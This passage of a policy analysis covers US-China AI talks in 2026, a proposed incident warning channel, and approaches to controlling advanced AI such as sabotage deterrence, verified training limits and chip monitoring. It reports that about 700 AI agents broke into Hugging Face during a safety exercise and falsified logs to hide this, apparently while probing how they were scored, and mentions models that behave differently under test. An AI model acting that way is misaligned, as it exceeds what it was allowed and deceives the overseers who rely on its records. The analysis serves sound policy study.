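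| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | Established | Agreed to establish |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Warning channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

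The passages are otherwise almost identical, so officials had probably agreed on the wording together and left open what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, and that the parties could discuss terms as the technology developed. The ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account, and the Chinese text kept "AI".

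The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI of every kind, but researchers have long used it for systems far beyond human ability. Unless both governments always use the broader meaning, an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that no superintelligent system was involved. A definition of "incident" would remove this problem, but neither text contains one.

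In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would call for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) found that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

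The leaders also described the aim differently. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. A warning channel suits both positions because it doesn't require either government to regulate its developers more strictly, at least until they decide what developers must report.

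Separately, the two militaries agreed to complete a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but valued the working groups it created, which could help keep disputes from escalating. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

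### Shenzhen and an unwritten understanding

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two countries were setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as saying the work had begun "at President Donald Trump's direction". VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the channel was operating.

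Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), which cites Xinhua. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

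The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted humans to be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These are different commitments. Many warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, since a crew may have only seconds to react. A rule covering any military decision could forbid this if the gun used AI, while a rule covering only the launch of major operations would not. "Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute is involved but can hardly have checked them.

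VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentions the understanding, so the record doesn't settle what the leaders meant. The Lima statement covered fewer decisions, but both governments published it. Unless Beijing publishes its own version of the Shenzhen understanding, a future government in either country can deny that it exists. Neither country had been eager to sign broader commitments. In February 2026, 35 countries endorsed principles for military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, but the United States and China did not.

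Military commanders also have a reason to resist such limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. He expects commanders under pressure to come to rely on AI recommendations if there are no clear limits. He also said there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price".

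Trump's position on civilian AI was also unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which Trump said that both he and Xi wanted regulations. But VOA reports that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He might accept national rules and reject international ones, though he hasn't said which rules he has in mind.

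### The round planned for 27 November

The two governments confirmed that they would hold the next round of the AI dialogue on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site. To prepare, officials discussed the agenda and who would attend, both in person and online, again as part of the trade talks. It is unconfirmed whether the round took place and whether the incident channel was working by early December.

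Specialists had expected little from the meeting. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's CSET told VOA that the most realistic goal was to start discussing how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution expected no major breakthrough, but thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. By that standard, a single exchange of notes about recent accidents would be a success, but a small one, because the two governments had held their first talks on AI risk in Geneva two and a half years earlier.

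### How an incident channel would work

A government can't warn another about an accident it hasn't heard of. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need systems that require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Each would then have to pass a report through several stages:

1. A developer discovers that its system has done something dangerous and tells a government office.
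2. Technical staff establish what happened, whether it is still happening and whom it may affect.
3. They compare the incident with a threshold that both governments have agreed on.
4. If it meets the threshold, a designated official sends a warning through the channel.
5. Officials in the other country acknowledge the warning, pass it to anyone at risk and ask questions.

The United States has no general federal requirement to report AI safety incidents. The nearest equivalent is a California law, in force since January 2026, that gives large frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report within 24 hours and can do so to any appropriate authority. The state office may forward reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

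China has had a faster reporting rule since November 2025, although it wasn't written for AI. Companies must report larger cybersecurity incidents on their networks within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. The rule best fits a company reporting an attack on itself. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report that its own agent had broken into somebody else's computers.

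Triolo suggests that the two countries should notify each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings but also many more, including some about accidents that did no damage. Staff who received dozens of minor reports a week might overlook a serious one. Chan's threshold would avoid this problem, but a warning might come only after serious harm had occurred.

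The two governments could send routine reports between technical staff and reserve urgent calls for serious harm. Sisson similarly says that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or comparably critical infrastructure should quickly reach the leaders. She also separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. Governments have reason to report the accidents, but a government that ordered an attack would not announce it through the channel.

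The staff who answer must understand AI systems well enough to judge a report and must be available at night. Triolo thinks they could work in existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. Bessent and He can't do this job, and their trade negotiators lack the expertise. CAISI already tests Chinese models for the US government and would be an obvious American candidate, but China might hesitate to report accidents to a body that also evaluates its developers as competitors.

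A crisis channel could also fail if either government refuses to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing refused.

Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but only if it protects sensitive information. A short warning could state when the incident began, what kind of computers the agents entered, which internet addresses they used and whether they were still active, without describing how the developer had built the model.

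The hardest thing to share is the weakness that let the agents in. Defenders need to know about it to fix it, but attackers can use the same information. Since 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days, and American officials suspect that Chinese hackers benefit from these reports. Those officials would be reluctant to describe an unfixed flaw in widely used software to China, even if Chinese hospitals ran the same software.

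### The Hugging Face break-in as a test case

In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the model library Hugging Face during a safety exercise. They also falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to Reuters reporting cited by VOA. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and concluded in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the exercise was scored.

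No US–China channel existed then. The table shows what information one could have carried. It uses the dates in OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's coverage from August 2026, and the deadline in California's law.

| Date | Event | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | None, since OpenAI had not traced the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | An intrusion of unknown origin |
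| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | An accident at OpenAI, with technical details |
| 4 August | California's 15-day deadline, if the law applied | The same, two weeks later |

Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion first, but only OpenAI could have explained it. Whether California's law required OpenAI to explain it is debatable. Because no one was killed or injured, the most relevant part of the law covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Falsified logs look like deception, but the law exempts behaviour in tests designed to provoke it, and lawyers could argue about whether this test was designed for that and how much the deception increased the risk.

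Washington would then have had to decide whether to tell Beijing. Under Triolo's threshold it would have done so, because the agents gained unauthorised access to an American company's computers. Under Chan's it probably would not have, unless investigators found serious economic damage. Either way, Beijing had a practical interest in knowing, because Chinese developers publish many of their models on Hugging Face and would have wanted to be sure that nobody had altered them.

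The earliest useful warning would therefore have reached Beijing on 20 July, four days after the break-in became public. A channel would have given Beijing more details and someone to question, but it would have saved hardly any time. It could save more time when a company keeps an accident from the public, provided that the law requires the company to tell its government. In his September interview with CNBC, Bessent held OpenAI's management, rather than the agents, responsible for the attack, and said the laboratories were free to slow down whenever they liked. Holding management responsible afterwards doesn't ensure that the government hears of an accident quickly.

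The delay would have been more dangerous if the agents had entered a server in Shanghai. This is a realistic possibility, since VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. The Chinese operator might have alerted the authorities within hours. Beijing would have seen an attack coming from American computers and asked Washington whether it was responsible. Washington could honestly have denied it but, until 20 July, could not have identified who was responsible. The channel would therefore have to carry questions as well as warnings, and each government would need to be able to question its own developers within hours.

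Beijing would also have had to decide whether to believe the answer, because a government that had ordered the attack would call it an accident too. OpenAI's records of what its agents did would have been the best evidence, but sharing them could have revealed how the company tests its models, and the agents had falsified some of the logs.

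## 2025–2026: Ways to control advanced AI while the rivalry lasts

The incident channel would help the two governments respond to an accident. Researchers, executives and former officials have also proposed five ways to reduce the danger beforehand without ending the competition. The United States could keep a lead and use it to work on safety. Each government could threaten to sabotage a reckless project by the other. The two could agree to limit training and check that both comply, or they could work together on a few technical problems. Each could also regulate its own developers. These approaches differ most in how much each government would have to know about the other.

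### Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on developers to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Companies would continue training but take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets that nobody gave them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

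Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show how stronger ones might deceive people. Current models do show such behaviour, so he expects that an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as how the finished models behave.
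2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. They would need government support, because competition law may forbid such agreements.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, published in The New Indian Express, describes four possible levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

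The plan relies on an American lead, which Amodei wants to protect. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, strengthening protection against model theft, and acting against unauthorised distillation. Anthropic had taken this position before. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who led the American delegation in Geneva and later joined the company, told a Senate hearing that chips and chipmaking tools were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

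*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Amodei proposed that American law require risk assessments, testing, audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the general pace of progress and on AI's ability to improve itself without people. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by then.

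The approach does not require China to share American values or let anyone inspect its data centres, at least until the third step, but it assumes that the United States would use advanced AI better than China would. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a response in Global Times that called the plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". Beijing has an obvious reason to read it this way, because the plan would have American developers slow down voluntarily but would slow Chinese developers by denying them chips.

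Some American critics also question the assumption. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these.

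David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objects from the opposite side. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes him as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". If he is right, the country cannot give up any of its lead.

### What a slowdown would do to the lead

A slowdown in the United States would hold back Chinese developers, because they learn from American models and papers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also makes this argument. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates how much Chinese developers gain by following US developers, including by buying training data months later for a fraction of the price.

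The article uses an Institute for Progress estimate that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. This advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that lead by about half.

These figures can be used to estimate roughly how much of their lead American developers would lose by giving up half their computing power. Sixteen times as much computing power is four doublings, so if each doubling adds equally to the lead, each adds 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. Halving American computing power would therefore reduce the lead without distillation from 13 months to 9.75. If distillation still gained China 6.5 months, the actual lead would fall from 6.5 months to 3.25. If distillation instead still closed half of the gap, the actual lead would fall only to about 4.9 months.

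Delaying releases would hurt the American lead less. ChinaTalk expects that the true gap would stay about the same or even widen if American developers tested every finished model for another six months before releasing it. Ordinary safety rules would also have little effect. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1% to 2%.

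Amodei's wish to stop distillation complicates this argument. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If such defences worked completely, the American lead would grow, but a later American slowdown would do much less to slow China, so each month of delay would shrink the lead by closer to a full month.

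The New Indian Express makes a different objection, using the model of Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader may pause while the laggard races to catch up. In that model, the laggard stops racing when it expects greater harm from losing control, but a shortage of chips doesn't make it stop. The formulas support this, but they also show that in a winner-takes-all contest with σ = 0.1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts a racing laggard's chance of beating a paused leader from 38% to 8%, and the risk of catastrophe from about 6% to 1%. Chip controls could therefore make a Chinese race less dangerous without persuading China to stop, provided that the United States actually paused.

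It is uncertain whether pacing AI development would work, partly because nobody has a good measure of how fast developers are moving. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. A company could obey a limit on computing power and still make the same progress with better methods.

A narrower trigger might be easier to apply. Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work whenever a model fails. Fist, Khan and colleagues proposed in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or wider use of existing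 AI. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing research this way outweigh the drawbacks, and they also want to extend the American lead.

### The case against racing at all

A country that keeps a lead so that it can be careful is still racing. In their 2025 paper *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against even a powerful country's own interest. It increases the risk of catastrophe, they write, and winning may bring less than supporters of racing expect, because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers completely. They think cooperation, and perhaps carefully designed deterrence, could secure most of the benefits at much lower risk.

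Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in an AI race. The United States could lose it. The race could start a war, for example by tempting a weaker nuclear power to automate its launch decisions. And people could lose control of the winning system. They also report that some analysts think espionage would make any lead short-lived, in which case a government would take these risks for a temporary gain.

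Supporters of a lead answer that it gives a country room to be careful. Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could give up part of its lead to do extra safety work at the critical moment, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues doubt several steps in this plan. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. Washington would also have to value safety enough to give up part of its advantage, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of this in the Trump administration's policy.

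China's public behaviour suggests that it isn't trying to reach superintelligence first, and the case against racing is strongest if that is true. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Triolo's article in The Cairo Review, criticises American policymakers for treating the competition as zero-sum, on the theory that whoever first reaches something like general intelligence wins. Anthropic argues instead that democracies must lead and that America's main task is not to squander its advantage in computing power. The two sides disagree partly about China's intentions, which neither can observe, and partly about how much a lead matters.

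Rendall and colleagues want the United States to work on safety, both alone and with others, instead of racing, and to avoid provoking China into a contest. If China began to race anyway, the United States could respond, but it would have lost some time. Whether to race therefore depends on whether that loss would be worse than the danger of starting a race that China didn't want.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

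Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested a harsher form of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that any country making an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI would face sabotage from its rivals. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. A government could move through increasingly severe measures:

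1. Its spies learn what the rival's project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the training data, the weights or the training process.
3. Open cyberattacks disable power plants or the cooling systems of data centres.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centres.

Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments make these steps clear in advance and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A country that expects sabotage should then hold back even without a formal agreement. The approach requires no shared values and relies on espionage instead of inspections. A large lead offers no safety under it, because the leader becomes the most likely target.

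A government would have to recognise the danger of a rival's project early enough to stop it, and critics doubt that it could. Suppose the government thinks the project has a probability p of giving the rival dominance, which it would count as a loss of 100. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project and would bring an expected loss of 20 from retaliation. Attacking is worthwhile if p × 0.5 × 100 is greater than 20, which means p must be above 40%. Early in the project, p may seem lower than that. By the time the evidence is strong, the developer may have copied the weights elsewhere. If that lowers the attack's chance of success to 20%, attacking wouldn't be worthwhile even if the government were certain that the project would succeed.

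The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it is to see what a developer's systems are doing. OpenAI took about a week from the start of the attack to establish that its own agents were probably responsible. A foreign intelligence service would have had much less information. AI progress also has few visible thresholds comparable to a nuclear test. The same data centre can train a more dangerous model without any change that a satellite could photograph.

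Rendall and colleagues add that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that cyberattacks might not stop a project. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But they think one might take the risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, since the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

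Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that espionage can help a government see when to act. A frontier project has many employees and usually poor security, so a capable government can probably learn a good deal about it. If this is right, the threat can work even when the rival isn't certain when to act, because the developer's government doesn't know how much its rival has seen.

This reply conflicts with Amodei's plan. Strong security protects a lead against theft, but it also hides the project from the rival whose threats are supposed to restrain it. If American developers became very hard to spy on, Beijing might have to choose between trusting them and attacking on weak evidence.

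Supporters of enforcement also disagree about how openly to threaten. In an interview in Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, the host asked Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who advise the US government on AI risk, whether the government should get bombs ready in case some data centres go rogue. Jeremie replied that "certain things don't have to be said". Leaving a threat unsaid avoids provoking a rival, but the threat can't deter a rival that has never heard it.

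### Agreed limits on training, and how to verify them

An agreement could openly forbid training runs above a certain amount of computation, or allow them only after specified safety tests. Neither government would have to approve of the other's political system, but both would have to fear losing control of AI enough to accept inspectors. A large lead would make agreement harder if the leading country saw no need for limits and the other refused limits that would keep it behind.

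The main technical problem is finding something to limit that inspectors can observe. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI self-improvement to the Soviet–American limits on missiles. The newspaper objects that satellites can count missiles, but nobody has built an instrument that measures how fast AI improves itself.

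Computing power is the best available substitute. In a 2025 study for RAND, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, using security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people. They concluded that a state could eventually use these methods, but that researchers had yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. The table combines these methods with the simpler task of counting chips.

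| Layer of checking | What it could establish | Main weakness | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How much computing power a country has | Chips hidden or smuggled earlier | Possible for new chips; incomplete for old ones |
| Data-centre inspection | Where large clusters are and roughly how hard they work | Small sites; spying by inspectors | Possible now if both governments agree |
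| On-chip mechanisms | Where a chip is and what it has computed | Tampering by the state that holds it | Location checks exist; reliable checks on use need years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | What staff know about secret projects | Fear of punishment | Possible now in some countries |

**Chip counts.** Few companies can make advanced chips, so a register could record each chip as it leaves the factory, and inspectors could then check random samples. If a country registered a million chips and secretly used 1% of them for a forbidden project, inspectors able to recognise that use would have a 95% chance of finding it by checking 300 chips. But sampling can't find a chip that isn't on the register. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. One percent of that would equal about 6,600 H100s, more than three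 times the number of chips DeepSeek reported using to train V3.

**Data-centre inspection.** Satellites can spot the largest data centres by their buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A cluster the size of V3's is much harder to find, because it draws only about three megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary office or factory building. Inspectors on site could measure power use and the traffic between chips, which is unusually heavy during early training. Inspection has become more difficult with the growth of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. This stage is harder to recognise because the model spends much of its time writing answers, as it does when it serves customers.

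**On-chip mechanisms.** A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software for checking a chip's location.

Checking what a chip computes is much harder. In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights during training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. A false record would probably fail this test. The method would require chips that a government with a well-equipped laboratory couldn't alter, and a place where inspectors could repeat the calculations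 without leaking the developer's secrets. China would also have to trust monitoring equipment in chips designed by an American company, and Beijing was already suspicious of the H20.

**Whistleblowers.** A secret project needs engineers, and some of them may talk. If 500 people know about it and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it within a year, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. If each has a 0.05% chance, that falls to 22%. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but an arrest could frighten all of them at once. California's law protects some employees who warn of catastrophic risks. But a Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a state project could be prosecuted for revealing secrets, and so could an American who told them about a classified one.

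Several imperfect layers of verification can still support an agreement, because a country that cheats has to get past all of them. They only need to detect a large violation before it produces a decisive advantage, and the time available depends on how quickly a secret computing cluster could overtake the declared ones.

Better methods will gradually shorten that time. Rendall and colleagues note that algorithmic improvements will probably let developers eventually build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 310 in five years. A limit on computing power could therefore allow more time for safety research, but it probably couldn't hold forever.

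Politics may be a greater obstacle. The Harris brothers interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a US–China treaty won't happen if the present situation continues. In Shapira's interview, Jeremie Harris says this is because the Senate would have to ratify it. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because American presidents can make agreements in other ways. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers, for example, took effect after ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress approved it.

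The brothers expect that only an accident that kills many people, which they call an "AI Chernobyl", would get the two leaders to agree to stop. Jeremie adds that the technology to reliably verify that China had halted doesn't exist today. An emergency agreement made without it would depend almost entirely on trust.

There is a case for preparing early, even if neither government wants limits now. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress recommended that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. Its report was a response to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Preparing would not commit either government to a limit, and much of the work, such as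 testing tamper-resistant seals on computers that hold no secrets, would reveal nothing about either country's models.

### Technical cooperation that gives little away

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research rivals could do together without too much risk. They considered four dangers: joint work might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm, such as by planting a flaw in shared software. They found verification research and the development of shared protocols most suitable.

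The risks of cooperating on safety testing depend on what the two countries share. American and Chinese researchers could agree on how to record the conditions of a safety test, so that each side can understand the other's results. This would reveal almost nothing about either country's models. If they instead exchanged the most effective questions for testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, those questions could help a weapons programme.

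American specialists who discussed the new dialogue at the Brookings Institution in October 2026 favoured starting small, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sandboxes (closed computing environments) that models cannot escape. Chan proposed "selective sharing", starting with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, before negotiating what each side must disclose. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a framework for now because he thought the two countries saw the risks differently and lacked the data for such negotiations. He considered standards, principles and guidelines more realistic.

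During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The American government didn't have to trust Soviet leaders to prefer that only they could fire Soviet missiles. Rendall and colleagues cite this precedent to argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of superintelligence, so a country that learns how to prevent this has reason to publish the method.

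Many AI safety methods are harder to separate from the product than a lock is from a bomb. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Similarly, a method that makes an AI agent more reliable could make a military agent more useful. Bucknall and his co-authors propose judging each area of AI safety separately and excluding those where the danger is too great, but for some methods nobody will know the military value until later.

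Cooperation of this kind requires little checking, because neither side promises to hold back. It also doesn't depend much on who leads, though the leader usually has more secrets to lose. The same features limit what it can achieve, because a developer in a hurry can skip a sandbox, however good it is.

American and Chinese researchers would also start from weaker ties than their number of joint papers suggests. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) covers nearly two million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021 and compares the number of joint papers and citations between countries with the numbers expected if each country's links were random. American and Chinese researchers worked together more often over time, but their joint papers increased more slowly than the two countries' output would predict, and the shortfall grew. France,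 Italy, Canada, Japan and several other countries moved closer to both. Researchers there could host joint work that would be politically difficult in the United States or China.

### Separate rules for each country's own developers

Each government can also regulate its own developers without any agreement. In practice the two systems already cover different dangers.

California's law sets the most developed requirements in the United States. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also publish a report when they release a new model. The state doesn't approve models before release. New York has passed a similar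 law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

China relies mainly on the security assessments in its 2023 rules on generative AI. Under a national standard that took effect in November 2025, providers should test their services with at least 2,000 questions, most of them about political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights. The authorities also published a broader, voluntary AI safety framework in September 2025 that covers loss of control and help with biological and other weapons. Chinese regulators therefore have more power to stop a release, but their binding tests cover little of the danger that concerns California.

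| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Main binding rules | State laws, above all California's | National rules on services for the public |
| Before release | Developer publishes its own risk report | Security assessment and registration for many public services |
| Main dangers covered | Mass casualties, major damage, loss of control | Political content, discrimination, personal rights |
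| Models used only inside the company | Developer reports on catastrophic risk | Largely outside the generative AI rules |

A common computing threshold would affect the two countries differently. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about five times the computing power of California's threshold to train Grok 4, while Moonshot used about a seventeenth of the threshold to train Kimi K2.5. If both countries adopted this threshold, it could exclude most leading Chinese models, even though they trail the best American ones by only months. Rules based on tested capabilities would avoid this problem but would require good tests.

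The US government has also shown that it can take a model off the market without a specific law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to Claude Fable 5, including access by foreign citizens inside the United States. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reports that the model went on sale on a Tuesday and was offline by that Friday, apparently after officials heard that users could get around its safeguards. The government can act quickly this way, but companies can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen. Leicht's *Locked Down* reports that in August the administration refused to publish its long-awaited framework for access to frontier models. It describes government control as growing through improvised steps, some of which officials later partly reverse.

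Congress is considering a more regular approach in the FRONTIER Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican. According to Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, the bill would make requirements like California's and New York's national, and add an emergency power to shut systems down and a licensing scheme for the very largest developers. But it would permanently override state laws, and it would not require reducing catastrophic risk below any particular level. It might also have little effect if the Commerce Department official responsible for enforcing it weren't interested.

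Developers' own safety frameworks fill some of the gaps. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish documents that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each requires. In China, Zhipu promised to publish such a framework when it signed international commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a detailed one in July 2025, with warning levels for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Their framework doesn't bind DeepSeek or Moonshot.

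Competition can weaken such promises. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that OpenAI changed its framework in 2025 to allow looser requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and still keep stronger safeguards than the competitor. The clause isn't limited to American competitors, so a Chinese release could trigger it. Governments could do the same, each relaxing its rules because the other's look weaker.

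National rules can still be worthwhile if they don't match. If a developer lost control of a system, its own country would probably be among the first to suffer, so each government has a reason to prevent accidents at home whatever its rival does. If safety rules affect the race as little as Astral Codex Ten estimates, a government also gives up little by acting first.

Each government can check some of the other's rules without a treaty. When Chinese developers publish weights, American and British institutes can test the safeguards, as they did with K3. Chinese evaluators have more difficulty testing closed American models because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access from China. American developers could reduce this imbalance by publishing fuller test results or by letting evaluators that both governments trust examine their models. Neither side could learn much this way about models the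 other keeps for internal use.

### The five approaches compared

The table rates each approach as of early December 2026. Readiness means whether governments and developers could use the approach at that time, not whether it would work.

| Approach | Need for shared values | Need for checking | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead and spend it on safety | Low between the two governments; assumes that American leadership is safer | Moderate: evaluators inside American developers, and a good estimate of the lead | Partly in use; nobody has agreed on a limit to the pace |
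| Deter by threatening sabotage | None | High: each side must recognise a dangerous project in time | Means of attack exist; neither government has announced clear thresholds |
| Verified limits on training | Low, if both governments fear losing control | Very high | Chip counts and inspections could begin; reliable checks on use need years |
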